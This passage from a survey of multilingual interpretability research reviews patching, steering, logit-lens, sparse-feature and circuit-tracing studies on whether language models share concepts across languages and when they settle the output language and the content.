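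Native speakers who examined the answers found that some of the improvement came from the model choosing a different meaning. The French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". Without a patch, the model gave "avocado", which the answer key marked as wrong, but with the average vector patched in, it gave "attorney". Other languages have separate words for the two, so only the intended sense is common to all the vectors. The average similarly stopped the model from copying the French "tour" as English "tour" instead of translating it as "tower". Körner and colleagues conclude that such gains are changes in behaviour rather than better translation.

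The Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow", although both are possible translations. An average keeps what the languages have in common and loses what only one of them expresses. A distinction like that between the French *fleuve* and *rivière* would probably disappear too, and a scoring method that accepts every synonym would not detect the loss. The experiment cannot show whether the model normally keeps such distinctions.

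**The common part could still lean towards English.** Averaging removes only what varies between the source languages. Suppose the toy vectors have a seventh entry, which is 2 in every language and brings the vector closer to English words. The average of this entry is also 2, so averaging doesn't remove it. A concept can therefore be independent of language in the experiment's sense even if the concept space leans towards English, as Wendler and colleagues proposed.

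The result is also compatible with the translation account. If the model turned the German, Dutch and Russian words into an internal version of English "book", their vectors would largely agree and averaging them would do no harm. The experiment counts against the entangled hypothesis, but that hypothesis covers only direct translation from one language to another, so the model could still be using a pivot language.

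Körner and colleagues provide some evidence by also patching in vectors from a prompt that only copies an English word. If later layers translated from English, these vectors should be ideal. When the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the English vectors did no better than the averages that excluded English, and sometimes worse. The comparison is uneven, since the averages draw on dozens of prompts and each English vector on one. The two would also perform equally well if the model had already converted every language into English internally. Still, the result gives no sign that an English source has a special advantage.

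In OLMo-2-7B, which was trained on an English corpus that contains other languages only by accident, the English vectors generally worked better than the averages, especially early in training. The difference was much smaller in EuroLLM and in Apertus-8B, whose training data covers 1,811 languages. How far the shared part leans towards English thus seems to depend on the training data. Researchers need other tools, such as sparse features, to find out what this part consists of.

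**Do single nouns represent language use in general?** Single nouns are probably a favourable case. The original 200 words name common, visible things that most languages have a word for. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, and that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways. The later study included abstract and rare nouns, and the results there were worse. In translation from French and Spanish into English, the least frequent concepts came out wrong more often with the averaged vector than without it.

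Both studies leave out verbs, grammatical words and sentences. Schut and colleagues found that prepositions and determiners rarely decode to English in some models, so there is reason to expect other kinds of words to behave differently. Prompting a model to translate also gives it a task that a shared concept would make easy. The model could use a shared representation to translate "book" and rely more on language-specific ones to continue a story.

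### The semantic hub hypothesis

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on whole sentences. The hypothesis is named after a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates meanings from sight, hearing and other sources. For language models, the hypothesis is that inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors in the middle layers, whichever language they are in, and that if one language dominates the training data, these vectors are also close to that language's tokens.

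To test the first part, the researchers took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and compared the vectors at the last token. Raw similarity is hard to interpret, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even unrelated sentences can have similar vectors. They therefore subtracted a baseline at every layer:

s = cos(h(x), h(x′)) − average of cos(h(x), h(u))

Here x is a sentence, x′ its translation, and u an unrelated sentence in the same language as x′. A positive s means a sentence is closer to its translation than to other sentences in the translation's language. In all four models tested, s was positive, and it was highest in the middle layers.

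Some similarity between languages may come from the texts themselves. *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* reports that small models, each trained on a single language, also arrange sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. That study compares the overall arrangement of the vectors, whereas Wu and colleagues use a stricter test of whether the languages share a space by comparing the vectors directly within one model.

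BLOOM, one of the four models, was trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages. Its representations of translated sentences were also close together in the middle layers, but the logit lens showed no clear language there and mostly returned symbols without an obvious meaning. A model can therefore have a shared space that does not look like English or any other language.

Similar vectors might still be a by-product that later layers don't use, so the researchers also steered the models. To make the tone positive, they subtracted the vector for "Bad" from the vector for "Good" at layer 17, multiplied the result by 5, and added it at the start of a Spanish or Chinese text that the model then continued. For a negative tone, they reversed the subtraction. They used 1,000 openings in each language and compared steering with the English words to steering with "Bueno" and "Malo" or their Chinese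 equivalents.

In Llama-3, steering with English words changed the tone about as well as steering with words in the language of the text, with little loss of fluency. The effect was sometimes small. In Llama-2, for example, the Spanish continuations had an average sentiment score of 0.144 without steering. Steering with English words for a negative tone lowered the score to 0.097, with a standard deviation of 0.024 across ten runs, while the Spanish words left it at 0.143.

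English tokens had larger effects with other kinds of input. They made Llama-2 switch to a different form of a Python function call in up to 67 percent of cases, and made Chameleon, an image model, name the wrong colour in more than 80 percent.

The sentiment experiment shows that later layers respond to an English vector while the model writes Spanish, but tone is a much coarser property than the meaning of a word. An English "good" could also change a Spanish sentence if the model translated through English. BLOOM would have been a better test of whether the model holds a concept apart from language or translates through English, because it has no dominant language to translate through, but Wu and colleagues steered only the two Llama models in this experiment.

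## When are the output language and the content settled?

Dumas and colleagues found that when Llama-2-7B translates words, it settles the output language a few layers before the concept. But their experiment covered only single nouns in one prompt format, and the patched vectors always came from prompts with Italian as the output language. Researchers have since run similar experiments on whole sentences and on factual questions, and for the factual questions the order at first seems reversed.

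### Good and bad translations of the same sentence

If a vector from a good translation improves a bad one, the vector may have supplied the meaning of the sentence, the output language, or only general information about how to do the task. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer of the University of Oslo designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers used collections of the same sentences in many languages to find sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, they found 550 sentences that Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google, translated well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into English. A trained scoring model gave the translations from Hindi at least 0.9 and those from Kashmiri less than 0.5. The two runs have the same content and differ only in language.

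Each prompt contains five example translations and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. The researchers took the vector at that colon from the good run and put it into the bad run, one layer at a time. They did this only while the model chose the first token of its translation, then let it write the rest unpatched.

They used 22 pairs of directions. In seven of them, such as the Hindi and Kashmiri pair, both runs have the same target language, so the patch cannot switch languages and any improvement should come from content. In the other fifteen, the target languages differ. For every pair, they compared four kinds of donor vector:

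| Donor | What goes into the bad run | What it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | The vector from the good translation of the same sentence | Content, language and task information |
| Shuffled | The vector from the good translation of a different sentence | Language and task information, with the wrong content |
| Mean | The average vector of all the good runs, rescaled to normal length | Whatever the good runs have in common |
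| Mean difference | The average good vector minus the average bad one, added to the existing vector | The same, if it amounts to a shift in a single direction |

The effect cannot depend on the content of a particular sentence if all four donors have the same effect, but it can if the matched donor does better than the others.

### English at layer 16, content at layer 17

In six of the pairs, the good run translates into English and the bad run into another language. Patching Gemma before layer 15 made almost no difference, but between layers 15 and 16 the output switched to English with all four donors. Depending on the pair, 68 to 94 percent of the outputs ended up in English. On a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the correct English translation, the gain from patching rose from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matched donor and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the shuffled one. The mean and the mean difference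 did slightly better. So at layer 16 the vector carries the information that the output should be English, but nothing measurable about which sentence to write.

The effect of content appeared one layer later, at layer 17. In the seven pairs with a shared target language, the matched donor at that layer improved the translations by 1.8 points, while the shuffled donor made them 2.4 points worse. At layer 16, the two donors had differed by only 0.4 points. The improvement at layer 17 is small, but the harm is also evidence that the vector carries content, because a vector from the wrong sentence can distort the translation only if it contains something about that sentence.

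Qian and Scherrer repeated the test on reading comprehension, using passages and multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D. They chose 943 cases in which Gemma answered correctly when the text was in one language and incorrectly when it was in another. With the matched donor, accuracy was 0.22 at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at about 0.25, which is what guessing would give.

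This is good evidence that content begins to appear at layer 17, since the task is different and the score does not depend on wording. It is weaker evidence about whether the language or the content is settled first, because the answer is a letter that looks the same in every language. The vector at layer 17 might also hold only the letter B, and nothing about the passage that led to it.

The same order appeared in two other models. The table gives the onset layers, with relative depth in brackets:

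| Model | Layers | English | Content | Closely related target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 (0.47) | 17 (0.50) | 24 (0.71) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 (0.56) | 19 (0.59) | 28 (0.88) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 (0.41) | 14 (0.44) | 24 (0.75) |

Llama-3.1 is the least clear case. The switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13, and by layer 13 the matched donor is already slightly better than the shuffled one. A one-layer gap is weak evidence for two separate stages when the switch itself takes four layers. Dumas and colleagues also found less separation between language and concept in Llama-3 than in Llama-2.

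By layer 16, the model seems to encode whether the answer should be in English, even if it has not yet settled which other language to use. Swapping the layer-16 vector of a Chinese-target prompt for that of an English-target prompt changes the output, so the two vectors must already differ in a way that depends on the target language. Qian and Scherrer call the signal at this layer an English "default", but the swap would have no effect if every prompt produced the same default.

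### Why do other languages switch later?

When the good run's target was not English, the output language switched less often, and mostly at layers 22 to 24 of Gemma. Vectors from Chinese-target prompts turned at most 44 percent of Khmer-target outputs into Chinese. For closely related languages, the figures were 12 percent from Nynorsk (a written standard of Norwegian) to Swedish and 8 percent from Ukrainian to Russian.

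German was an exception, because vectors from Russian-to-German translation prompts switched the output about as early and as often as the English ones did. Qian and Scherrer therefore group English and German together as languages with Latin script and plenty of training data.

Neither property is enough by itself. Swedish also uses the Latin script but switched late and rarely, and Chinese and Russian switched late although both have a great deal of text. German is also only one case, and it was patched into runs that were translating Kashmiri into Chinese, which Gemma does badly. The language being replaced also seems to matter. When the bad run's target was Kashmiri, all four donors caused a switch at layer 17. The researchers say Gemma's Kashmiri is so poor that almost anything foreign overrides it.

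The weak results for related languages may also arise because Swedish and Nynorsk sentences can often begin with the same word. If the patch makes the model output a Swedish first word that also works in Nynorsk, the model can still continue in Nynorsk, as instructed in the prompt. The vector could then clearly favor Swedish, but this method would mostly fail to detect it.

An analysis without patching points to similar layers for some languages. When Gemma translates from English into Russian, the logit lens assigns Cyrillic tokens a total probability of 5 to 10 percent up to layer 23, then 38 percent at layer 24 and 97 percent at layer 33. These figures show when the lens can detect Russian output, but the model could have encoded the output language at an earlier layer.

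### Does the switch to English have its own sparse features?

If the switch to English depended on a few sparse features, it should be possible to produce it by turning those features up. Qian and Scherrer first measured how well features could rebuild the mean difference between the good and bad runs, which is the vector r in this formula:

R² = 1 − |r − r̂|² / |r|²

Here r̂ is the closest approximation to r as a weighted sum of 50 chosen features. An R² of 1 means the features rebuild r exactly. For the switch to English in Gemma, R² was 0.80 at layer 13, fell to 0.48 at layer 15 and 0.54 at layer 16, and recovered to 0.76 at layer 17. The features fit worst at the layers where the switch happens. Using 100 features instead of 50 raised R² at layer 15 only to 0.54.

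The researchers then added features associated with the good run's language, removed those associated with the bad run's, or did both. The share of English outputs stayed at 0 to 5 percent, the same as without intervention. The full vectors produced English in 76 to 97 percent of cases.

Closely related languages showed the reverse pattern. At layers 24 and 25, R² was between 0.91 and 0.95, so a small set of features captured the difference between languages such as Ukrainian and Russian almost completely. But changing those features did not switch the language. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the sparsity of a language signal is independent of whether it affects the output at the last-token position.

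This argument is stronger for English than for the related languages. For the related languages, even the full matched vector switched only 6 to 7 percent of outputs at these layers, compared with 0 to 3 percent without a patch, so there was hardly any effect for the features to reproduce. The results also depend on the quality of the autoencoder. Gemma's reconstructs the vectors with a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen's and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama's. Adding features failed to produce English in Qwen too, but this may only mean that the autoencoder missed the relevant part of the vector. The researchers did not run this test on Llama.

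Features were more useful for content. Some are active for nearly every sentence in a given direction, and others only for particular sentences. When the researchers removed the sentence-specific features from Gemma's matched vectors at layer 16, the English output's score rose by 4.6 points. From layer 17 on, removing them lowered the score, by 3.6 points at that layer and by 18.5 at layer 28. Sentence-specific information therefore starts to help at layer 17, which is also where the matched donor first gains an advantage.

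### What comes first when a model recalls a fact?

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "The capital of France is", which give a fact's subject (France) and relation (capital of) and leave the model to supply the object (Paris). They studied two decoders, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), and mT5, which processes the prompt with one stack of layers and generates the answer with another. All three were built to be multilingual, with training data more evenly spread across languages than Llama's.

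The facts came in English and ten other languages, and the researchers kept only those that a model answered correctly. This left very few in some languages. For example, EuroLLM got 2,332 right in English but only 42 in Japanese.

They then copied the last-token vector from an English prompt into another prompt at each layer. By choosing prompts that differ in different ways, they could tell which parts of the question the vector already contained:

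- **Relation or object?** The vector from "The capital of France is" goes into "The language spoken in Germany is". If the model answers "Berlin", the vector contained the relation but not yet the object. If it answers "Paris", the object had arrived too.
- **Relation or language?** The vector from "France's capital is" goes into a Spanish question about the official language of France. The Spanish "París" means that the relation had arrived but English had not. The English "French" means the opposite.
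- **Language or object?** The vector from "France's capital is" goes into a Spanish question about the capital of Germany. "Berlin", without the Spanish accent on the i, means that English had arrived but the object had not. "París" means the opposite.

In the second test, with Russian as the other language, EuroLLM gave the answer that shows only the relation in 62 percent of cases and the answer that shows only English in 9 percent. For Korean, the figures were 71 and 5 percent. For Vietnamese, the answer that shows only English was more common, at 8 percent compared with 4, on about a hundred examples. In the third test, with Russian, the answer that shows English without the object appeared in 64 percent of cases, and the answer that shows the object without English appeared in 5 percent. In both decoders, then, the relation generally reaches the last token first, followed by the language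 and finally the object.

For some languages, an English vector from the middle layers made the correct answer in that language more probable than the prompt's own vector did. A representation of a relation taken from English text can therefore help the model answer in Turkish or Korean.

mT5 did not show the same order. The relation and the language reached the last token at about the same layers, roughly 15 to 21 of its 24 decoder layers. The researchers suggest that this follows from its design. Every layer of mT5's decoder can consult the finished representation of the prompt, so it has no reason to collect information in stages. In an ordinary decoder, the vectors at earlier positions are still changing from layer to layer, and the last token may do best to read each piece of information when it is ready.

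### Are the two orders really opposite?

Fierro and colleagues contrast their result with word translation, where the language came first. Much of the contrast depends on what counts as content. In factual recall, the relation, which is part of the question, arrives before the language. The answer arrives after the language, just as the translated concept does. Word-translation prompts have no relation that could vary, because they all ask for a translation. Both results therefore fit a single order, in which the kind of answer is settled first, then the language, and then the particular answer.

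*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) found something similar with short phrases. French puts the noun first in "voiture verte" ("green car"), while Dutch puts the adjective first in "rode stoel" ("red chair"). The researchers took the vector from a prompt about the red chair in Dutch and patched it into one about the green car in French. In Llama 3 8B, the most probable next word changed as follows:

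| Layer of the patch | Most probable next word | What the patch has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | "voiture" (French "car") | Nothing |
| From 14 | "verte" (French "green") | Word order |
| From 17 | "groene" (Dutch "green") | Word order and language |
| From 19 | "rode" (Dutch "red") | Word order, language and content |

The stages came in the same order in eight of nine combinations of three models and three kinds of phrase. However, the evidence that word order is a separate stage is fairly weak. On average, patches raised the probability of a word that reflected a change in word order alone by at most 0.10, and by 0.02 or less in mGPT, the smallest model.

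Differences between languages may explain the late switches in *Language Defaults Before Content*. Qian and Scherrer did not test Italian, the language that Dumas and colleagues patched in. Italian has the same script as English and plenty of training data, so it would probably switch early in Gemma, as German did. If so, the word-translation result may apply mainly to similar languages, and patching in Chinese or Russian might have given a later onset.

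But *Separating Syntax from Language* gives some reason to doubt that script is the whole explanation. One of its datasets covers Chinese, English, Russian, Japanese and Turkish. In Llama 3, the effect of the patched language, averaged over the language pairs, was greatest at layer 14, even though the donor's output language was English in only 6 of the 36 combinations. Some pairs may switch later than the average suggests, but this result would be surprising if languages in other scripts never switched before layer 24.

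The way researchers score the output may explain part of the difference. Dumas and colleagues, and *Separating Syntax from Language*, measure only the probability of the next token. Qian and Scherrer identify the language of a whole generated sentence. After the first token, the model can again use the original target language in the prompt, and one Chinese word may not be enough to keep the output in Chinese when the prompt specifies Khmer. English may be easier to continue because the model was trained on so much of it. Scoring only the first tokens of the same outputs would test this explanation.

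Prompt format could matter too. Translation prompts name the output language and show it in five examples, whereas a factual prompt leaves the model to infer the language from the wording of the question, which might take more layers. None of these studies varied the format while keeping the task the same. Fierro and colleagues used only English donors, so they could not test whether English arrives earlier than other languages would.

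Registering the output language is also different from producing a word in that language. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) proposes that models recall facts through an English-centred mechanism and convert the answer into the target language in late layers. This is compatible with the patching results, even though it seems to put content before language. A model could register in its middle layers that the answer must be in Russian, find the answer in a form closer to English, and produce the Russian word only near the end. The same distinction explains how patching can change the output language at layer 12 of Llama-2-7B even though Chinese words do not become the logit lens's top predictions until the last few layers.

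### Why does the token position matter?

What a layer represents depends on the token position. In the word-translation prompts that Dumas and colleagues used, at the position of the word to be translated, layer 10 already represents the concept, but at the last token it only marks the place for an answer.

Fierro and colleagues found a similar division by adding random noise to the subject of a question, which damages the answer, and then restoring parts of the model to their original state. In EuroLLM, restoring the early layers at the last token of the subject helped recover the answer, as did restoring the layers near the end of the model at the last token of the prompt. Blocking the last token's access to the subject did the most harm in later layers. The model seems to process a subject such as "France" at its own position before passing the result on. XGLM lacked the early effect at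 the subject, so not every decoder shows this division.

Last-token patching shows when information has become available at that position. The computation may have taken place earlier, at another position. An onset can also come later than the first arrival of the information. Suppose that layers 10 to 13 each read the language label in the prompt and add 1 to an entry for that language at the last token. A researcher patches a vector from an Italian prompt into a Chinese one:

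| Patch after layer | Italian score from the donor | Chinese score added by later layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | Chinese |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | Italian |

Information about the language began to arrive at layer 10, but the measured onset is layer 12 because the patch works only once the donor contains more evidence for Italian than the remaining layers will add for Chinese. An onset therefore depends partly on how many later layers keep adding information from the prompt.

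Whole sentences raise a further problem, because every token that the model writes becomes the new last position. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the position that matters most instead of always using the end of the prompt. To study language, they compared a normal prompt with one whose examples were in a mixture of target languages. To study meaning, they kept the right language but replaced the example translations with unrelated sentences. They gave the model the correct translation one token at a time and measured how far its predictions under the two prompts diverged:

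D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability of token x with the normal prompt, Q(x) is its probability with the altered one, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero if the two predictions are identical. The researchers patched at the position where D was largest, which is not necessarily the first token of the translation.

Across 20 translation directions, a few attention heads accounted for most of the effect, and language and meaning depended on largely different heads. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5 percent of heads for language shared about 23 percent of its members with the top 5 percent for meaning (a Jaccard index of 0.13). When the researchers added the average output of about 1 percent of the heads for each task, the model could translate about as well from a prompt with no instructions as from one that named both languages. They added these vectors at every token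 of the translation, whereas Qian and Scherrer patched only before the first token.

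## What do circuit tracing and sparse features add?

Patching can show that a vector or an attention head affects the output language or the meaning, but not how the model computed that vector. Circuit tracing is meant to show this by breaking a single run of the model into parts with readable labels and calculating how much each part adds to later ones. A researcher can then follow the steps from prompt to answer and test them with interventions.

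### How to trace a circuit

Each layer of a model contains attention heads and a *feed-forward layer*, which processes the vector at each token position separately. It uses thousands of artificial neurons, most of which respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains little. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the feed-forward layers with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a second network trained to produce the same outputs from sparse features.

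Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active if it finds enough of the direction it responds to. It can then add to the feed-forward output at that layer and at every later one. If aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, and Wₖ→ⱼ holds the learned weights from layer k to layer j, the transcoder's version of the output at layer j is:

ŷⱼ = W₁→ⱼ a₁ + W₂→ⱼ a₂ + … + Wⱼ→ⱼ aⱼ

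Training minimizes the difference between ŷⱼ and the original output, plus a penalty for active features. This leaves about a hundred features active at each token position. Features in an ordinary transcoder write only to their own layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the cross-layer version gives much simpler circuits.

The next step is to draw an *attribution graph* for one prompt. It links the tokens of the prompt to the active features, the features to one another, and all of these to the possible output tokens. The link from feature s to feature t has the value

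A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between the two features on this prompt. The input to t is the sum of all its incoming links, and t becomes active if the sum passes a threshold.

Suppose a feature promotes the French word "grand" and has a threshold of 4. A feature for LARGE has an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A feature for French text has an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 1, so it contributes 3. The total of 5 exceeds the threshold, so the "grand" feature becomes active. On an English prompt, the French feature is inactive, so the total is only 2 and the "grand" feature does not activate.

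Real graphs can have millions of links even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that most influence the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20 percent less of the behaviour. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

### What does the replacement leave unexplained?

The transcoder only approximates the feed-forward layers it replaces. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for those layers in an 18-layer test model, the most probable next token stayed the same for 50 percent of prompts. They had left out easy prompts, where the original model was more than 80 percent confident, and prompts that it got wrong.

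To study a particular prompt, researchers add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the original output at every layer and position. These differences appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret and which have no incoming links. Researchers also keep each attention head's pattern (how much it reads from each position) as it was in the original run. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved, but not why the head read from a particular position.

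With both adjustments, the output matches the original model's exactly. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way. A graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by suppressing or adding features in that model.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe are successes, which can show that a mechanism exists but not how common it is.

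### The opposite of "small" in three languages

One of these cases is multilingual. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The prompts are *The opposite of "small" is "* and its French and Chinese equivalents, which use "petit" and 小. The correct answers are "large" or "big" in English, "grand" in French and 大 in Chinese.

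The three graphs have much the same structure. Features for small size become active at the word "small", "petit" or 小. At the last token, features for antonyms become active in the middle layers. Together, these two groups activate features that promote words for LARGE. Other features at the last token track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in a French text. They activate a feature for the right word in that language, such as the Chinese word for "big".

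Lindsey and colleagues put 27 features in groups they call multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The count of 10 is the better measure of a shared mechanism, because an active feature may have little effect on the answer. By that measure, the circuits overlap a good deal but are not the same.

The researchers then replaced each part of the computation in the original model:

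| Part | Where its features are | Replacement | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Last token, middle layers | Antonym to synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | The word "small", early layers | Small size to heat | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Last token, first few layers | One language to another | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

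The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is direct evidence for a shared concept representation, since the later layers used a feature found in English to produce a Chinese word. The experiment also separates the task from the concept and the language, as Feucht and colleagues did with attention heads.

The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the synonym prompt, and the answer changed only at about four times. Such strong interventions may push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use. But the answer changed at about the same strength in all three languages, as one would expect if the model uses the same features for each.

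Haiku's language features are in the first few layers, whereas Dumas and colleagues could change the output language of Llama-2-7B only by patching from layer 12 onward. This could be because the models differ, or because patching can start to work at a later layer than the one where the information first appears. It is harder to explain why language features switched the output in Haiku but had no effect when Qian and Scherrer added them in Gemma. The Haiku task required a single word and the Gemma task a whole translation, and the researchers used different kinds of dictionary at different depths.

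The graph is weakest at the step from "small" to "large". The interventions show that the antonym features matter, but the graph does not explain how they turn one concept into its opposite. They seem to do so by changing where attention heads read from, and the method takes attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their own approach.

### In what sense is English the default?

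The three languages share the operation and the operand, but the last step is more direct in English. The multilingual features for LARGE often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the corresponding words in other languages. Those words depend more on an intermediate feature specific to that word and language.

The features for English quotation marks are also unusual in that their direct effect on the features for LARGE is weak and mixed. They mainly suppress other features that would make "large" less likely and its equivalents in other languages more likely. One suppressed feature, for example, promotes words for LARGE in French and other Romance languages. An English prompt therefore makes "large" more likely mostly by suppressing competing features, whereas a French prompt has to promote the French word.

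Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku has a multilingual representation with English as its default output, meaning that a concept leads to an English word unless something else intervenes. Qian and Scherrer use "default" differently, for a signal in Gemma's middle layers that the answer should be in English.

This supports the shared-concept account and locates at least part of the English bias in the connections from concepts to words. It could also help explain why the logit lens shows English words. The lens skips the remaining layers, including any features there for French or Chinese words, which leaves only the direct connection from the concept to the vocabulary. That connection is strongest for English.

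Still, this evidence comes mostly from reading the connections in graphs for a few prompts. The three interventions do not test the proposed English advantage, because none of them removes it to see whether the default changes.

Anthropic's summary for general readers describes the concept of largeness as "translated out into the language of the question." The graphs show this translation going from a concept to a word, with no sign that the model first picks the English word "large" and then looks up its Chinese equivalent.

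### How much do languages share at each depth?

To see whether the pattern extends beyond antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph. For each layer and pair of languages, they then measured

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

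If an English paragraph activates 40 features in a layer, its French translation activates 50, and 30 features are active in both, the overlap is 30 out of 60 distinct features, or 0.5. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared by both languages. Lindsey and colleagues note that this fits the idea of detokenization and retokenization. In the French antonym graph, for example, they saw the model combine the tokens of "contraire" ("opposite") and activate multilingual features for the concept.

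According to Anthropic's summary, Haiku shares more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. These pairs are the most informative because the two languages in each use different scripts. English and French have many words and names with the same spelling, which could activate the same features without any shared meaning.

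This result seems to conflict with Schut and colleagues' suggestion that small models might rely on English because they have less room for separate representations. If larger models used their extra room for separate representations, their languages should share fewer features. But comparing two models gives only weak evidence of a trend. Each model also has its own transcoder, which could account for part of the difference. Machine translations may also follow the original more closely than human ones would, which could raise the overlap in both models.

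### Shared features for grammar

Haiku's multilingual circuits concern the meanings of content words in three languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) studies grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. It compares Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90 percent English, with Aya-23-8B, which its developers designed for these 23 languages.

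They trained a classifier for each category in each language, using vectors from layer 16, halfway through the models. A sparse autoencoder broke the same vectors down into features. To find out which features each classifier relied on, they estimated the effect of changing each one:

effect ≈ (slope of the classifier's score with respect to the feature) × (change in the feature's activation)

This method avoids running the model separately for every feature. The researchers kept the 32 most influential features for each category and language and compared the lists. The overlap between languages reached 50 percent for some categories, and results were similar in both models. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

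Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and tested the classifiers again. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. Without these features, average accuracy for Llama-3 fell to 61 percent, which they describe as close to chance. When they removed only the most widely shared quarter of the multilingual features, accuracy still fell to 64 percent. Removing a small set of features common to many languages was therefore enough to cause most of the drop.

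The prominent gender feature at layer 16 of a mostly English model is evidence against a strict version of the translation account, in which the middle layers hold only English words. English has "he" and "she" but doesn't mark the gender of a table or a river, so under that version these layers should lose most gender information. The feature is compatible with a looser version, in which the vector holds an English word along with extra information for the target language.

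The removal test shows which features the classifiers use, but the models may use different ones. The researchers therefore changed single features while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation and checked whether the translation changed, for instance from present to past tense. Changing one feature was often enough to change the translation this way, and it rarely affected other grammatical categories.

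For some categories, though, one feature was not enough. The researchers had to tune the strength for each category and language, and very high values could make a model produce nonsense. Some features with a large effect on the classifiers also had little effect on the translations. The results show that some grammatical features work across languages, but not that all of the shared features on the lists help to produce text.

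The autoencoders may also have influenced the results, since they learned their features from mostly English text. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the features could reconstruct the model's activations on other languages well, but the autoencoders could still miss features that matter only in Turkish or Hebrew, which would make the shared features look more important than they are.

### Does a shared space need a dominant language?

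Llama-3 and Aya differ in much more than their mixture of languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse and colleagues varied the mixture directly. They trained small models, with 68 and 177 million parameters, on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the training text. Another model was trained on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. They trained cross-layer transcoders for these models and also examined Llama-3.2-1B.

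They measured sharing by looking at the texts that activate each feature. If P(ℓ) is the proportion of these texts in language ℓ, the feature's score is the entropy

H = −Σ P(ℓ) · log P(ℓ)

H is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for one that responds equally to all of them. Average H rose from the early layers to the middle and fell again towards the end, whatever the share of English. It peaked at layers 5 and 6 of 12, a relative depth of 0.42 to 0.50, both in the model without English and in the model with equal amounts of all five languages.

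This is good evidence that shared middle layers do not depend on English. It agrees with the results for BLOOM, which has a balanced training mixture, but here the researchers removed English. A high H does not prove shared meaning, because a feature for digits or punctuation would also respond to every language.

The attribution graphs show more clearly what the features do. When the prompt was a list of the four seasons and the answer was a content word, the models used the same groups of middle-layer features in all five languages. When the answer was a preposition, as in "It was a piece" or "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup"), the features were mostly specific to one language. Schut and colleagues saw a similar division with the logit lens, so it is probably not just an artifact of attribution graphs.

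The first version of the paper presented the results as evidence for pivot-language representations. The latest version claims shared multilingual representations instead, although it still uses the term "pivot languages". The newer claim fits the evidence better. The same features are active in several languages, and a model with no English has the same layout, but neither result shows a model translating into a particular language before it answers.

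### Late features for the output language

Harrasse and colleagues also looked for the features that determine the output language. In the late layers, they found a few features for each language that are active on 50 to 100 percent of its tokens. Like the language-specific neurons in other studies, these features respond more to a text's language than to its content. Their activations can be calculated as a weighted sum of early-layer features and token vectors, so the late layers seem to get the language from information that was available early on.

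Lindsey and colleagues found early features for opening quotation marks in Haiku. Such features appeared in these models too, but only in certain contexts. The early features may be specific to prompts with quotation marks, while the late features are more general.

The researchers tested the late features by setting those for one language to zero and adding those for another, using activations from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language moved well up the ranking of possible next tokens, but they usually had to change other features or adjust the strength of the intervention to make it the top prediction. The late features therefore help select the output language but do not control it alone.

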